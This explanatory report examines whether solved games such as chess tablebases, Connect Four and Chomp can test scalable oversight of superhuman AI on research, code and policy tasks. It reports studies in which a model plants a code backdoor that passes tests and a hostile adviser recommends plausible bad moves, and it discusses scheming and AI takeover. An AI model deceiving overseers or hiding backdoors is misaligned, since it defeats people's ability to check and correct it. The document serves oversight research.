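# Solved games as evidence about overseeing superhuman AI on open-ended tasks

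## What a solved game supplies and what open-ended work lacks

A solved game is a game, or part of one, for which someone has computed the result under best play, usually for every position. Noughts and crosses and Connect Four are solved, as is chess with seven or fewer pieces on the board, but chess from its opening position is far from solved. Mathematicians have studied games in this way for more than a century. AI safety researchers took up solved games much later, because AI systems now produce work that the people responsible for it cannot always check, and a solved game is one of the few settings in which a mistake can be detected even if no human could have seen it.

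### Judging work above the human ceiling

Most supervision depends on the supervisor's ability to do the job, or at least to recognise a good result. The human ceiling is the level of difficulty beyond which the best humans can neither solve a problem nor reliably judge an answer to it. An overseer, the weaker person or model supervising a stronger system, can still form an opinion of an answer to a problem above the ceiling, but that opinion is weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

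In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Many fuzzy tasks are harmless. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though few people could define exactly what makes it one. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. An AI system that learns from the approval of fallible judges will tend to make the mistakes those judges overlook.

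The search for remedies is called scalable oversight, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. Proposals include having two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and splitting a hard question into parts that a person can check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case in which a frontier laboratory has used such a protocol in production. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

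Testing a protocol against that standard requires questions that are too hard for the overseer but have known answers. If the questions are too hard for any human, people can't judge which answers are correct. Bowkis and colleagues suggest staying within human ability and having a non-expert oversee work that an expert can grade. A solved game instead provides correct answers even for positions that defeat the best living players, because a computer has worked them out exhaustively, without relying on expert opinion. Garrido Merchán (2026) writes in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* that correctness in a game small enough to enumerate is "decided rather than estimated".

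### Minimax value, blunders and tablebases

The games in question have two players who move in turn, with no dice and no hidden cards. Ernst Zermelo showed in 1913 that any finite game of this sort has a settled result under best play: a win, if one side can bring it about whatever the other does, and otherwise a draw, because each side can then avoid losing. Every position therefore has a minimax value: its result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly from there on. Write v(s) for the value of position s to the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and write T(s, a) for the position after move a. In an unfinished game the value is the best that any legal move secures:

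v(s) = max over a of −v(T(s, a))

The minus sign appears because the next turn belongs to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss. A move that reaches this maximum preserves the value of the position. A move for which −v(T(s, a)) is smaller than v(s) is a blunder. It worsens the minimax value for the player who makes it, for instance by turning a win into a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) applies this definition to human chess and notes that a player in a lost position cannot blunder, because the position's value is already as low as it can be.

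A value oracle is a procedure that returns the exact value of any position or answer. For chess endings, the value oracle is an endgame tablebase, a complete table of exact results for all positions with a given small number of pieces. A program fills the table by working backwards from checkmate. It lists every arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black, and marks each checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if any legal move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as a loss if every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program repeats this marking, recording how many moves away the mate is, until a pass adds nothing new. All remaining positions are draws. Because captures and promotions lead to endings with other pieces, the program needs the tables for those endings first.

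No chess judgement goes into the tables, so their results can contradict expert opinion. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops by setting up a fortress. The tables show that the bishops generally win, though mate can take as many as 78 moves. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) remarks that correct play in such endings is sometimes "artificial" and counter-intuitive to humans.

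A strong chess program cannot replace the table of solved positions. Such programs beat the best humans, but for most chess positions nobody can certify that their play is perfect, meaning free of blunders. Anderson and colleagues explain that marking human moves against a program's preferences can wrongly count a move as an error, because the program may rank one move above another even when both lead to the same result.

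Claims that a game is "solved" also need checking, because the word has three meanings. An ultra-weak solution gives only the value of the starting position. A weak solution, which checkers has, adds a strategy that secures this value from the start. A strong solution, which Connect Four has, gives best play from every legal position, including positions that only bad play could reach. An experimenter needs those positions when a weak player has already made mistakes. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a table of wins, draws and losses for the full board. It confirms that the first player wins by opening in the centre, on the 41st of 42 possible moves if the opponent delays the loss as long as possible.

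### Counting to 21

In one game small enough to solve on paper, two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total that starts at 0. Whoever reaches 21 wins, and nobody may go past it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used this game as a toy case in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* before turning to games that resemble oversight more closely.

We can solve the game by working backward from 21. A player who faces 21 has lost, because the opponent has just said it. A player who faces 17, 18, 19 or 20 can win by saying 21. Every move from 16 leaves the opponent one of those four totals, so 16 is a loss. A player who faces 12, 13, 14 or 15 can leave the opponent 16, so those totals are wins, and the same reasoning makes 11 a loss. Continuing down to 0 fills the whole table.

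| Total facing the player to move | Value | Winning move | Own moves needed to win | Blunder potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | win | leave 1 | 5 | 3/4 |
| 1 | loss | none | – | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | win | leave 6 | 4 | 3/4 |
| 6 | loss | none | – | 0 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | win | leave 11 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 11 | loss | none | – | 0 |
| 12, 13, 14, 15 | win | leave 16 | 2 | 3/4 |
| 16 | loss | none | – | 0 |
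| 17 | win | say 21 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 18 | win | say 21 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 19 | win | say 21 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 20 | win | say 21 | 1 | 0 |
| 21 | loss (game over) | none | – | – |

The player to move wins from 17 of the 22 totals and loses from the other five. The table reduces to one rule, which is to leave the opponent at 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21. After each of the opponent's moves, the winner adds the number that makes the two moves sum to five.

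The last two columns are difficulty scales, that is, rules that order problems from easy to hard. Distance to win is the number of moves the winning side needs when both sides play perfectly: five of the player's own moves from 0, and one from 17. Blunder potential, a measure that Anderson and colleagues introduced, is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If position P has n(P) legal moves and b(P) of them are blunders, then

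β(P) = b(P) / n(P)

This is also the probability that a player who moves at random blunders. At every winning total up to 17, three of the four legal moves are blunders.

Distance to win and blunder potential rank the difficulty of positions differently. By distance to win, 0 is the hardest winning total in the game and 17 is among the easiest, but by blunder potential they are equally hard. Totals 17 and 20 both have a distance to win of one, but blunder potential falls from three-quarters at 17 to zero at 20, where the player has only one legal move.

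Human errors in a close relative of the game follow distance to win. Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, had 72 people play 20 rounds of a race from 1 to 15 in steps of 1, 2 or 3. In the three groups of winning positions furthest from the end, two moves in three are blunders throughout, so blunder potential predicts equal error rates. The players erred 33 per cent of the time in the group furthest from the end, 21 per cent in the next and 5 per cent in the one after that, and never when they could win at once. (In chess endgames, by contrast, Anderson and colleagues found blunder potential a strong predictor of human error.)

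The difficulty had disappeared by the last round, when the 72 players made one error in 145 moves from winning positions. Afterwards, all of them described the optimal strategy as their own. Engels and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off when they asked language models to write programs that play counting to 21. Better models wrote better players until they found the optimal strategy, after which greater ability brought no further improvement. For a player who knows the rule, 0 is no harder than 17, whatever values either scale assigns them. This limits what such a small game can show about work beyond human ability. *Epiphany in the game of 21* (2010) treats a version with smaller steps as useful because it is at the limit of what people can solve.

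Chess endings, unlike counting to 21, may have no short rule for perfect play. Garrido Merchán had a language model write out game-playing neural networks number by number, with no training, and counted how many positions each network had to store as special cases. The network for Nim, the family of games that includes counting to 21, needed none. For two chess endings, the only exact network was in effect a tablebase, with one entry for every position. A shorter rule for those endings might still exist, since the count shows only what this method of construction required. But until someone finds one, a player cannot make these endings easy by learning a one-sentence rule.

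### Three tasks with no table to consult

Solving a game by filling in a table backwards from the end requires a complete list of positions and moves, undisputed results for the finished positions, and certainty about where each move leads. An open-ended task has no complete list of possible actions and no procedure that returns the exact value of a result. Research, code and policy all include such tasks, though they fail to meet the requirements for solving a game in different ways.

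One open-ended research task, which concerns Bowkis and colleagues, is judging whether a body of evidence shows that the next AI model is safe to deploy. They want a probability that the model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This task has no finished positions, because nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous model where it could do serious harm to see what happens. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or weaker models, and then judge how much these prove. The pieces of evidence also depend on one another. Ten reassuring papers that share a mistaken assumption provide much less evidence than ten independent ones, and there is no list of the assumptions to check. Hindsight would also settle less than it does in a game, because one model behaving well would not show whether the right estimate of the risk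 was 2 per cent or 20.

The coding task is to decide whether to accept a large change that AI agents have made to a working program. This task keeps more of what a solved game supplies, because the programming language has exact rules and tests give results within minutes. It lacks the complete list, because tests cover only a sample of the inputs the program may receive. Engels and colleagues based one of their oversight games on this gap. A model had to plant a backdoor in a program so that the program still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on an input the model chose. A machine-checked proof can close the gap where somebody has stated exactly what the program should do, but the reviewer still has to judge whether that statement captures what the users needed.

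Code review can also fail because there is too much code to read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code exceeds what an expert could understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Checking moves in a solved game involves no such shortage of attention unless an experimenter adds one, because looking up a value takes almost no time.

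Suppose a government must decide how much outside testing to require before a company may release a new AI model. Officials cannot list every option or be sure where any of them leads. They also have no agreed definition of winning, as chess players do. A strict rule might prevent an accident but delay a useful medical tool, and people who weigh safety and delay differently will judge that result differently. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) called policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of science, because nobody can describe them definitively and a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to measure the answers against. The government also cannot look up what would have happened if it had chosen differently, whereas a tablebase holds every branch.

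So the missing value oracle means something different in each case. The model either is scheming or is not, but the safety researcher lacks access to the answer. The code reviewer could, with extra work, determine exactly whether some components meet a written requirement. The policy adviser may be looking for a value that does not exist.

### External validity

External validity is how far a finding from one setting holds in another. It is easy to measure between two solved games. After the race to 15, 52 of Gneezy and colleagues' players moved on to a race to 17 in steps of 1 to 4. The positions to aim for changed from 3, 7 and 11 to 2, 7 and 12, so most of the old answers no longer worked, but players could still find the new ones by working back from the end. The new game offered more ways to go wrong, yet over ten rounds the players erred from the opening position 26 per cent of the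 time, compared with 52 per cent for the opening positions in the first ten rounds of the earlier race.

Bowkis and colleagues observe that nobody can directly measure how well a skill generalises to a task on which nobody can grade the performance. Researchers therefore have only partial evidence about whether skills transfer from solved games to open-ended tasks, and they hold roughly three views. Some expect transfer, including Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020). They think that a chess player who takes advice from a far stronger program of unknown loyalty can rehearse the problem people will face with superhuman AI. Sceptics reply that the wider world lacks exact rules and certain outcomes. Their doubt is consistent with *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, in which Barak and Edelman stress how hard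 the future is to predict. Others expect some ways of checking a stronger system to carry over to open-ended work, but not the success rates and difficulty scores measured in games.

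## The case for learning about oversight from solved games

To measure how many mistakes an overseer misses, a researcher needs many answers already known to be wrong. People who expect lessons from solved games to carry over to open-ended tasks start from this need. Experts can't supply such answers for play beyond human ability, but a value oracle can.

### Exact labels in large numbers

Garrido Merchán used a small Connect Four board, four columns wide and five rows high, to test a game-playing network that a language model had written. He checked it from all 104,399 unfinished positions, against every legal reply, and it secured the exact value each time. He writes that part of the appeal of such games is that "a failure cannot be attributed to an unlucky sample". Researchers can also check the labels against independent work. Before relying on his table for king and rook against king,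 he compared its counts of positions with an independent public computation, and its longest forced win, 16 moves, with a 1970 doctoral thesis. Both matched. Two panels of experts grading research proposals would rarely agree so exactly, and even if they did, they might both be wrong in the same way.

The labels are also quick to get. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* comes with open code for building and querying the full table. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) used a solver that evaluates most Connect Four positions in less than a tenth of a second. At a tenth of a second per position, one computer could label more than 800,000 a day. Labeling a position in a chess ending takes only a lookup, so Anderson and colleagues could use databases with millions of human games.

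Researchers usually rate game programs by playing them against each other, which Boige and colleagues say gives "no absolute reference". Two programs with the same blind spot could play each other for ever without either rating suffering. Exact values let a researcher put a price on each move instead. In the notation used earlier, and with no discount for slow wins, the regret of move a in position s is

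r(s, a) = v(s) + v(T(s, a))

The second value is the opponent's, so the sum is 0 when the move preserves the value of the position. It is 1 when the move turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and 2 when it turns a win into a loss. (Boige and colleagues use "blunder" only for a drop from win to loss.)

They also measured how accurately each program estimated the value of a position, which match results don't measure. A simple learning method produced more accurate estimates than their version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero's search was still useful for turning good estimates into good moves. For Othello and nine-by-nine Go, they had no practical exact solver and had to rely on match results again. Without a solver, researchers can still look for contradictions in a program's judgements, as *Evaluating Superhuman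 Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) did with a chess engine, but those judgements can be consistent and still wrong.

### Mistakes inside strong play

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used exact solvers to study the gap between strong play and perfect play. They trained small agents with AlphaZero's method. In this method, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search through possible continuations improves on its suggestions. The network then learns from the improved moves and from the results of games against itself.

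The Connect Four experiment consisted of 20 rounds of training with 700 games each, repeated from three random starting points. In the 60 complete games examined, the plain agent chose the solver's top move 78.5 per cent of the time (1,700 of 2,165 moves). Every game contained at least one miss, and the first came at about the second move on average.

Only some misses are blunders, because the solver ranks moves by speed as well as by result. If one move wins in eight turns and another in ten, choosing the slower win is a miss. Kong and colleagues print one game, move by move, that contains both kinds of miss. The agent opened away from the centre and turned a won game into a lost one. Three moves later, playing the other side, it chose a slower win than was available, which did not change the result. The first 14 moves contain seven misses, of which four are blunders. The agent therefore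 preserved the value of the position more often than the 78.5 per cent suggests.

Many of its errors did not show in the results of the games. In 814 positions, the player to move would have lost against perfect play, but that player won from 117 of them because the opponent failed to take advantage. Anyone judging those 117 positions by the final result would have wrongly thought the eventual winner was already ahead.

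The other game, Chomp, starts from a rectangular grid with a poisoned corner square. Players take turns picking a square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned square loses. The solver gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest non-negative whole number not given to any position one move away. A position numbered 0 is lost for the player to move, so a correct move leaves the opponent at 0, much as the winner at counting to 21 must keep leaving certain totals. Only winning positions have a correct move, so every miss in Chomp is a blunder.

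On square boards, a player can win by following a simple rule, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving two equal arms, and then copy the opponent's moves on the other arm. The plain agent made every winning move in the printed games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On a 10×11 board, which has only ten more squares than the 10×10 board but no such rule, it found the winning move 47.4 per cent of the time.

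Kong and colleagues then trained a second set of agents with help from the solver, adding a penalty whenever the network gave too little weight to the solver's best moves. They tested both sets in full games and on positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Agent | Games without a miss | Moves matching the solver | Random positions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 (58.9%) |
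| Connect Four | solver-supervised | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |
| Chomp 9×10 | plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| Chomp 9×10 | solver-supervised | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Chomp 10×11 | plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 (40.0%) |
| Chomp 10×11 | solver-supervised | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 (82.9%) |

On the 10×11 board, the supervised agent played 60 perfect games but blundered in six of the 35 random positions. Its perfect games contained only positions that arise when the first player never errs, and Kong and colleagues suggest that this left it brittle elsewhere. With only 35 positions, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 92 per cent, and the pattern was reversed on the 9×10 board. Still, the six blunders show that the agent did not play perfectly, and an overseer without a solver who watched only the 60 games would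 have had no reason to suspect this.

These agents were small and briefly trained, and Kong and colleagues scored them against solvers, not human opponents. The percentages don't measure how often the best engines err. Kong and colleagues also warn against assuming that the results hold beyond Connect Four and Chomp.

Leading chess engines make errors of the same kind, though far fewer. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared two of them with endgame tablebases on more than 18 million positions with three to five pieces. With search switched off, each engine played its network's immediate choice. Stockfish worsened the result in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, while Leela did so in 1.32 per cent of won positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones. Even a small search greatly reduced the mistakes in the four sets of positions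 where they tried it.

Human players could have spotted many of these mistakes. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87 per cent of Stockfish's errors came in positions where White was attacking the pawn, and human players seldom miss that capture. So although a tablebase finds errors reliably, a researcher who wants errors that no human would notice also needs evidence of what humans notice.

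The choice of label matters too. One of Garrido Merchán's networks played king and queen against king. It delivered checkmate in all 2,448 positions where it could do so in one move. In 3,000 full games it never needlessly lost its queen or allowed an avoidable stalemate, so it never blundered, leaving aside the rules that end drawn-out games. Yet it won only 9.13 per cent of those games against the most stubborn defence, because it moved without making progress until it reached the move limit. An overseer who checked each move only for blunders would have missed this problem, but one who used distance to win would have seen that only 39 per cent of the moves brought checkmate closer.

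### Chess as a model system

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) proposes chess as a "model system" for studying how people and stronger AI could work together. Biologists use fruit flies as a model system because they breed quickly and are easy to observe, and because some of what biologists learn from them holds for other animals. A model system for work between people and AI needs a task at which AI has surpassed people, a detailed record of human decisions, and decision-makers of widely varying skill. Chess engines had clearly surpassed the best human players by 2005. People played more than a billion online games in 2019 alone, with every move recorded, and rated players range from beginners to the world champion.

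Chess sites usually imitate a weak player by limiting how far ahead a strong engine searches. McIlroy-Young and colleagues used this record to test that method, and found that stronger versions of Stockfish predicted human moves better than weaker ones at almost every level of skill. This suggests that limiting search does not reproduce how weak humans play. Each version of their own program, Maia, learned from human games at a chosen level and does no search. At the level it predicted best, each version matched the human's move 51 to 53 per cent of the time, while Leela reached at most 46 per cent and Stockfish 41.

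This result matters for oversight experiments that use a weak AI in place of a human overseer. An engine with limited search may play at a person's overall level but overlook different things. An experimenter who wants to know which bad advice would fool people needs a stand-in that makes the mistakes people make, and chess is one of the few fields with enough data to build one.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether a person was about to make a serious mistake. It was right 71.7 per cent of the time on a test set in which half the moves were mistakes. They counted a move as a mistake if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, as estimated from Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish is fallible, so the labels were not exact, but using it let them include ordinary games of full chess, which gave them 182 million mistakes to train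 on. They hope their work provides a "road map" for other fields. What they offer is a set of methods, such as learning from human decisions at each level of skill, which do not depend on the percentages being the same elsewhere.

Chess can serve the same purpose in research on language models. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) chose it for *Reasoning Through Chess* partly because an engine can grade moves efficiently and better than any human. They taught one version of a small language model to name the best move and another to write out a good sequence of moves, then trained both further by rewarding good answers. The two versions were about equally strong, so a grader who looked only at the moves would not have noticed that their reasoning differed. The version taught single moves gave reasoning that did not fit the move it chose, while the reasoning of the version taught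 sequences stayed consistent.

### Rehearsing with a stronger adviser

Miller and colleagues expect more from chess. They think it can give people practice in dealing with a mind far stronger than their own. Their concern is a plan to restrict the first superhuman general AI to answering questions. They call such a system an "oracle"; this report calls it an adviser. They consider the plan only moderately promising, because a disloyal adviser could do harm through its answers alone. Researchers could study this problem early in chess, because chess programs were already far stronger than people.

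In their experiment, a player faces an opponent of about equal strength and receives advice before every move from an adviser much stronger than both. The adviser either tries to help the player win or tries to make the player lose by recommending bad moves that look good. The player knows how likely each kind of adviser is but not which kind is present. Miller and colleagues set the odds so that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, which means the player can benefit only by judging when to follow it.

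The experimenters would start with AI in every role and let the player and both kinds of adviser learn over millions of games. Humans would take the player's part later. The opponent would train separately, without adapting to the advisers, because people would probably first ask a powerful AI about the natural world, not about how to beat a rival who knew the AI existed. To see whether advice had any influence, the experimenters could make the player choose a move before hearing the advice, then either keep that move or switch to a recommended one.

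Experiments could measure the level of distrust at which players stop listening to advice. If players ignored all advice whenever the chance of a friendly adviser fell below 40 per cent, that would be worse for the plan than if they did so only below 20 per cent. Experiments could also show which strategy works best. If players did best by accepting only advice they could understand, that would suggest that comprehensibility is the key to using a stronger AI safely. Some games would be uninformative, because a player who is almost certain to lose risks little by following any advice. Miller and colleagues would therefore track the player's own estimate of the chance of winning, or use a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise a score and can always do worse.

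The experiment requires only a much stronger adviser, so it could be run in full chess, which is unsolved. But in an unsolved position, the experimenters could not always tell when a friendly adviser had made a mistake or when a hostile one had given sound advice to win trust. In Connect Four or tablebase endings, they could grade every recommendation exactly, regardless of what the players believed.

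An adviser that knew the exact value of every chess position would still not be a perfect adviser to humans. Miller and colleagues point out that two positions can both be draws although one is easy for a grandmaster to hold and the other is full of traps. Whether a bad move "superficially looks good" also depends on how people see chess. A hostile adviser has to know which moves will fool people, and a friendly one has to find strong moves that also look strong, which the best moves in tablebase endings often do not. Miller and colleagues treat the question of how an honest adviser could prove its honesty separately, as a signalling problem. The rehearsal argument gets some of its force from the fact that chess players taking advice face the human half of the oversight problem, which is deciding whom to trust about a move they cannot evaluate.

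Miller and colleagues hope for "useful and generalizable hints" but do not assume that the lessons will carry over, and they propose to test how general the hints are by changing the game. They would vary the gap in strength, the length of the adviser's messages and the odds that the adviser is friendly, then move on to Go and to games with chance, hidden information or more than two players. They would also try advisers whose aims only partly conflict with the player's, such as one that cares only about the opponent's queen being captured at some point. Another version has no opponent. The player picks inputs to a mathematical function and receives the output as a payoff. If the player can easily compute the output, a dishonest adviser can only waste a little time. The game is more interesting when the player has only some probability of judging the output correctly, which is closer to the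 position of someone reviewing research.

If the same ways of handling advisers worked across many such games, Miller and colleagues would see reason to suspect that those methods would also work with a powerful general AI. If the methods worked in only some games, researchers could look for the conditions under which they worked and consult such an AI only under those conditions. If players could not use the advice, the case for relying on a confined AI adviser would be weaker. Miller and colleagues also see a danger in good results, because developers who had outwitted a dishonest chess adviser might conclude that they could safely handle a far more general one.

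## The case against: research, code and policy have no exact value to look up

A researcher can grade an overseer in Connect Four because a table lists the value of every position. Sceptics argue that the grade is therefore poor evidence about open-ended work, which has no such table.

1. Both difficulty scales, blunder potential and distance to win, depend on exact values.
2. Nobody has such values for an open-ended task, and this is much of what makes the task hard to oversee. An overseer who could look up the answer would not need a protocol.
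3. Nobody can therefore place an open-ended task on either scale. Suppose overseers of chess endings catch 80 per cent of blunders in positions ten moves from a win. That predicts nothing about a research proposal, because nobody knows how far a proposal is from a "win".
4. A researcher who wants a prediction anyway has to replace the exact value with something available, such as test results or expert approval. The prediction is then only as good as the substitute, and experiments on solved games can't show how good it is, because they never needed one.

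Defenders of transfer can rightly answer that the overseer in a game experiment doesn't see the table either, so its position is realistic. But the experimenter does see the table, and uses it to drop protocols that fail and to find the difficulty at which the overseer starts missing things. A company that used the same protocol to review its research would get no such warning if its overseer began approving bad work, because it would see a run of approvals, just as it would if the work were good.

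Testing oversight on solved games may also make overseers look more capable than they would be on open-ended tasks. The fixed rules and undisputed endings that make a game solvable also help a weak overseer. A poor chess player can confirm that a recommended line is legal and ends in checkmate. Experiments confined to solved games can't show how much of an overseer's success comes from these features.

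### Planning on a board and in the world

Barak and Edelman give a further reason for doubt in their essay on whether an AI system could take control through plans too deep for people to follow. They argue that greater intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because uncertainty grows with time however able the planner is. They compare planning to weather forecasting, where elaborate models clearly beat simple methods over short periods but lose their lead in longer-range forecasts.

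Chess has no horizon beyond which outcomes become unpredictable. A position 78 moves from mate has as definite a value as a position one move from mate, and a player with a tablebase wins both. Distance to win therefore measures a kind of difficulty that enough computation can overcome. The outcome of a ten-year plan, however, may be impossible for anyone to predict, including the AI system that proposes it.

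A program learning chess can also try a move, see what follows and return to the same position, which nobody can do in the real world. Barak and Edelman add that when reward comes only at the end of a task, the learning signal may weaken exponentially with the task's length. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, a fraction (1 − p)^H of attempts reach a reward H steps away. When p is 5 per cent, 60 per cent of attempts reach a reward ten steps away, but only 0.6 per cent reach one a hundred steps away. A program can make up for this by playing millions of games, but a government can try a ten-year policy only once.

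Barak and Edelman's evidence from human careers is weaker. In data from Swedish army entrance tests, doctors had a higher average cognitive score (7.4) than chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees (6.7). They take this as a sign that cognitive ability helps less with long-range decisions. But companies choose chief executives for many reasons, and differences among people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. Also, when the essay was written, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) had achieved little outside games. It has since achieved more, though this has not made the world more predictable.

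For oversight, the argument bears mostly on policy. Barak and Edelman count software, bridge designs and scientific papers as short-term products that people can evaluate on their merits, while the strategy of a company or country "cannot be assessed with confidence until it is implemented". A commenter objected that science has long-range plans too. Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional spaces, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The objection seems right, because reviewers can judge a finished paper, but deciding whether a research programme deserves another five years is more like judging a strategy.

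### Code: tests, review and later use

Programmers have no value oracle, but they can test a change, ask somebody to review it, and see what happens once people use the program. If these measures agreed, a researcher could treat the result as something close to a label.

Experimenters usually treat a program as correct if it passes its tests, but the tests can be wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had language models argue about solutions to programming problems. On one widely used set of problems, the arguments exposed cases where the tests did not match the written specification, so the researchers built a corrected set. A tablebase doesn't have this problem, because the rules of chess fully determine what it should contain.

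Code review has changed quickly as AI has increased the volume of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The company counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes accepted into the program. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

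The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers read these post-merge results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain.

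These measures are also not fully independent checks. A change merges when a reviewer approves it, so once the company automates approval, the merge rate partly measures the automation. People can undo a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, and fewer people were reading the code. In chess, whether a move is a blunder doesn't depend on how many people look at it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. For successive generations of tools, the estimated effect of adoption shrinks at each stage towards a finished product.

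| What they counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The number of new apps rose broadly across four large marketplaces, but use of new apps in their first three months did not. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributes the gap between code and releases to human work that AI had not sped up, such as reviewing changes and launching products. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people take time to find good ones. Usage is therefore a late and ambiguous label for software quality. It also depends on whether anyone needs the program, however sound, and a popular program can still contain a serious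 security hole.

Given these figures, a researcher who graded the same AI system by merged changes, reviewers' comments and app use would reach three different conclusions about how well it was doing, and would have no table of exact values to check which was closest to the truth. The figures don't show that AI-written code is bad.

When AI reviews AI, people still have to check the reviews. In Bodkin and colleagues' survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid. The survey gives no evidence that AI review removes the problem of volume. They also examined 2,135 open-source repositories connected with AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 per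 cent of the changes with no trace of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when they weight the results by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it.

### Research: what a proof checker covers

Mathematics has the best substitute for an exact value. Lean, a proof assistant released in 2013, checks every step of a proof that mathematicians have written in its formal language. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as relief from a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can verify every result they rely on. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, even if no human could have found the proof or would have the patience to read it.

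On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 per cent came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). People have to check the other 400 or so by reading them. OpenAI cautioned that some results without a formal proof might contain mistakes, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

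OpenAI found errors in its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The company revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting the statements of results. The mathematician Alex Townsend was not surprised that one error had invalidated three papers, and he expected people to find more errors. The three withdrawals count only what somebody had noticed by the following day, so they do not establish an error rate of 0.4 per cent. With exact labels, a researcher could have calculated the true rate on the day of release.

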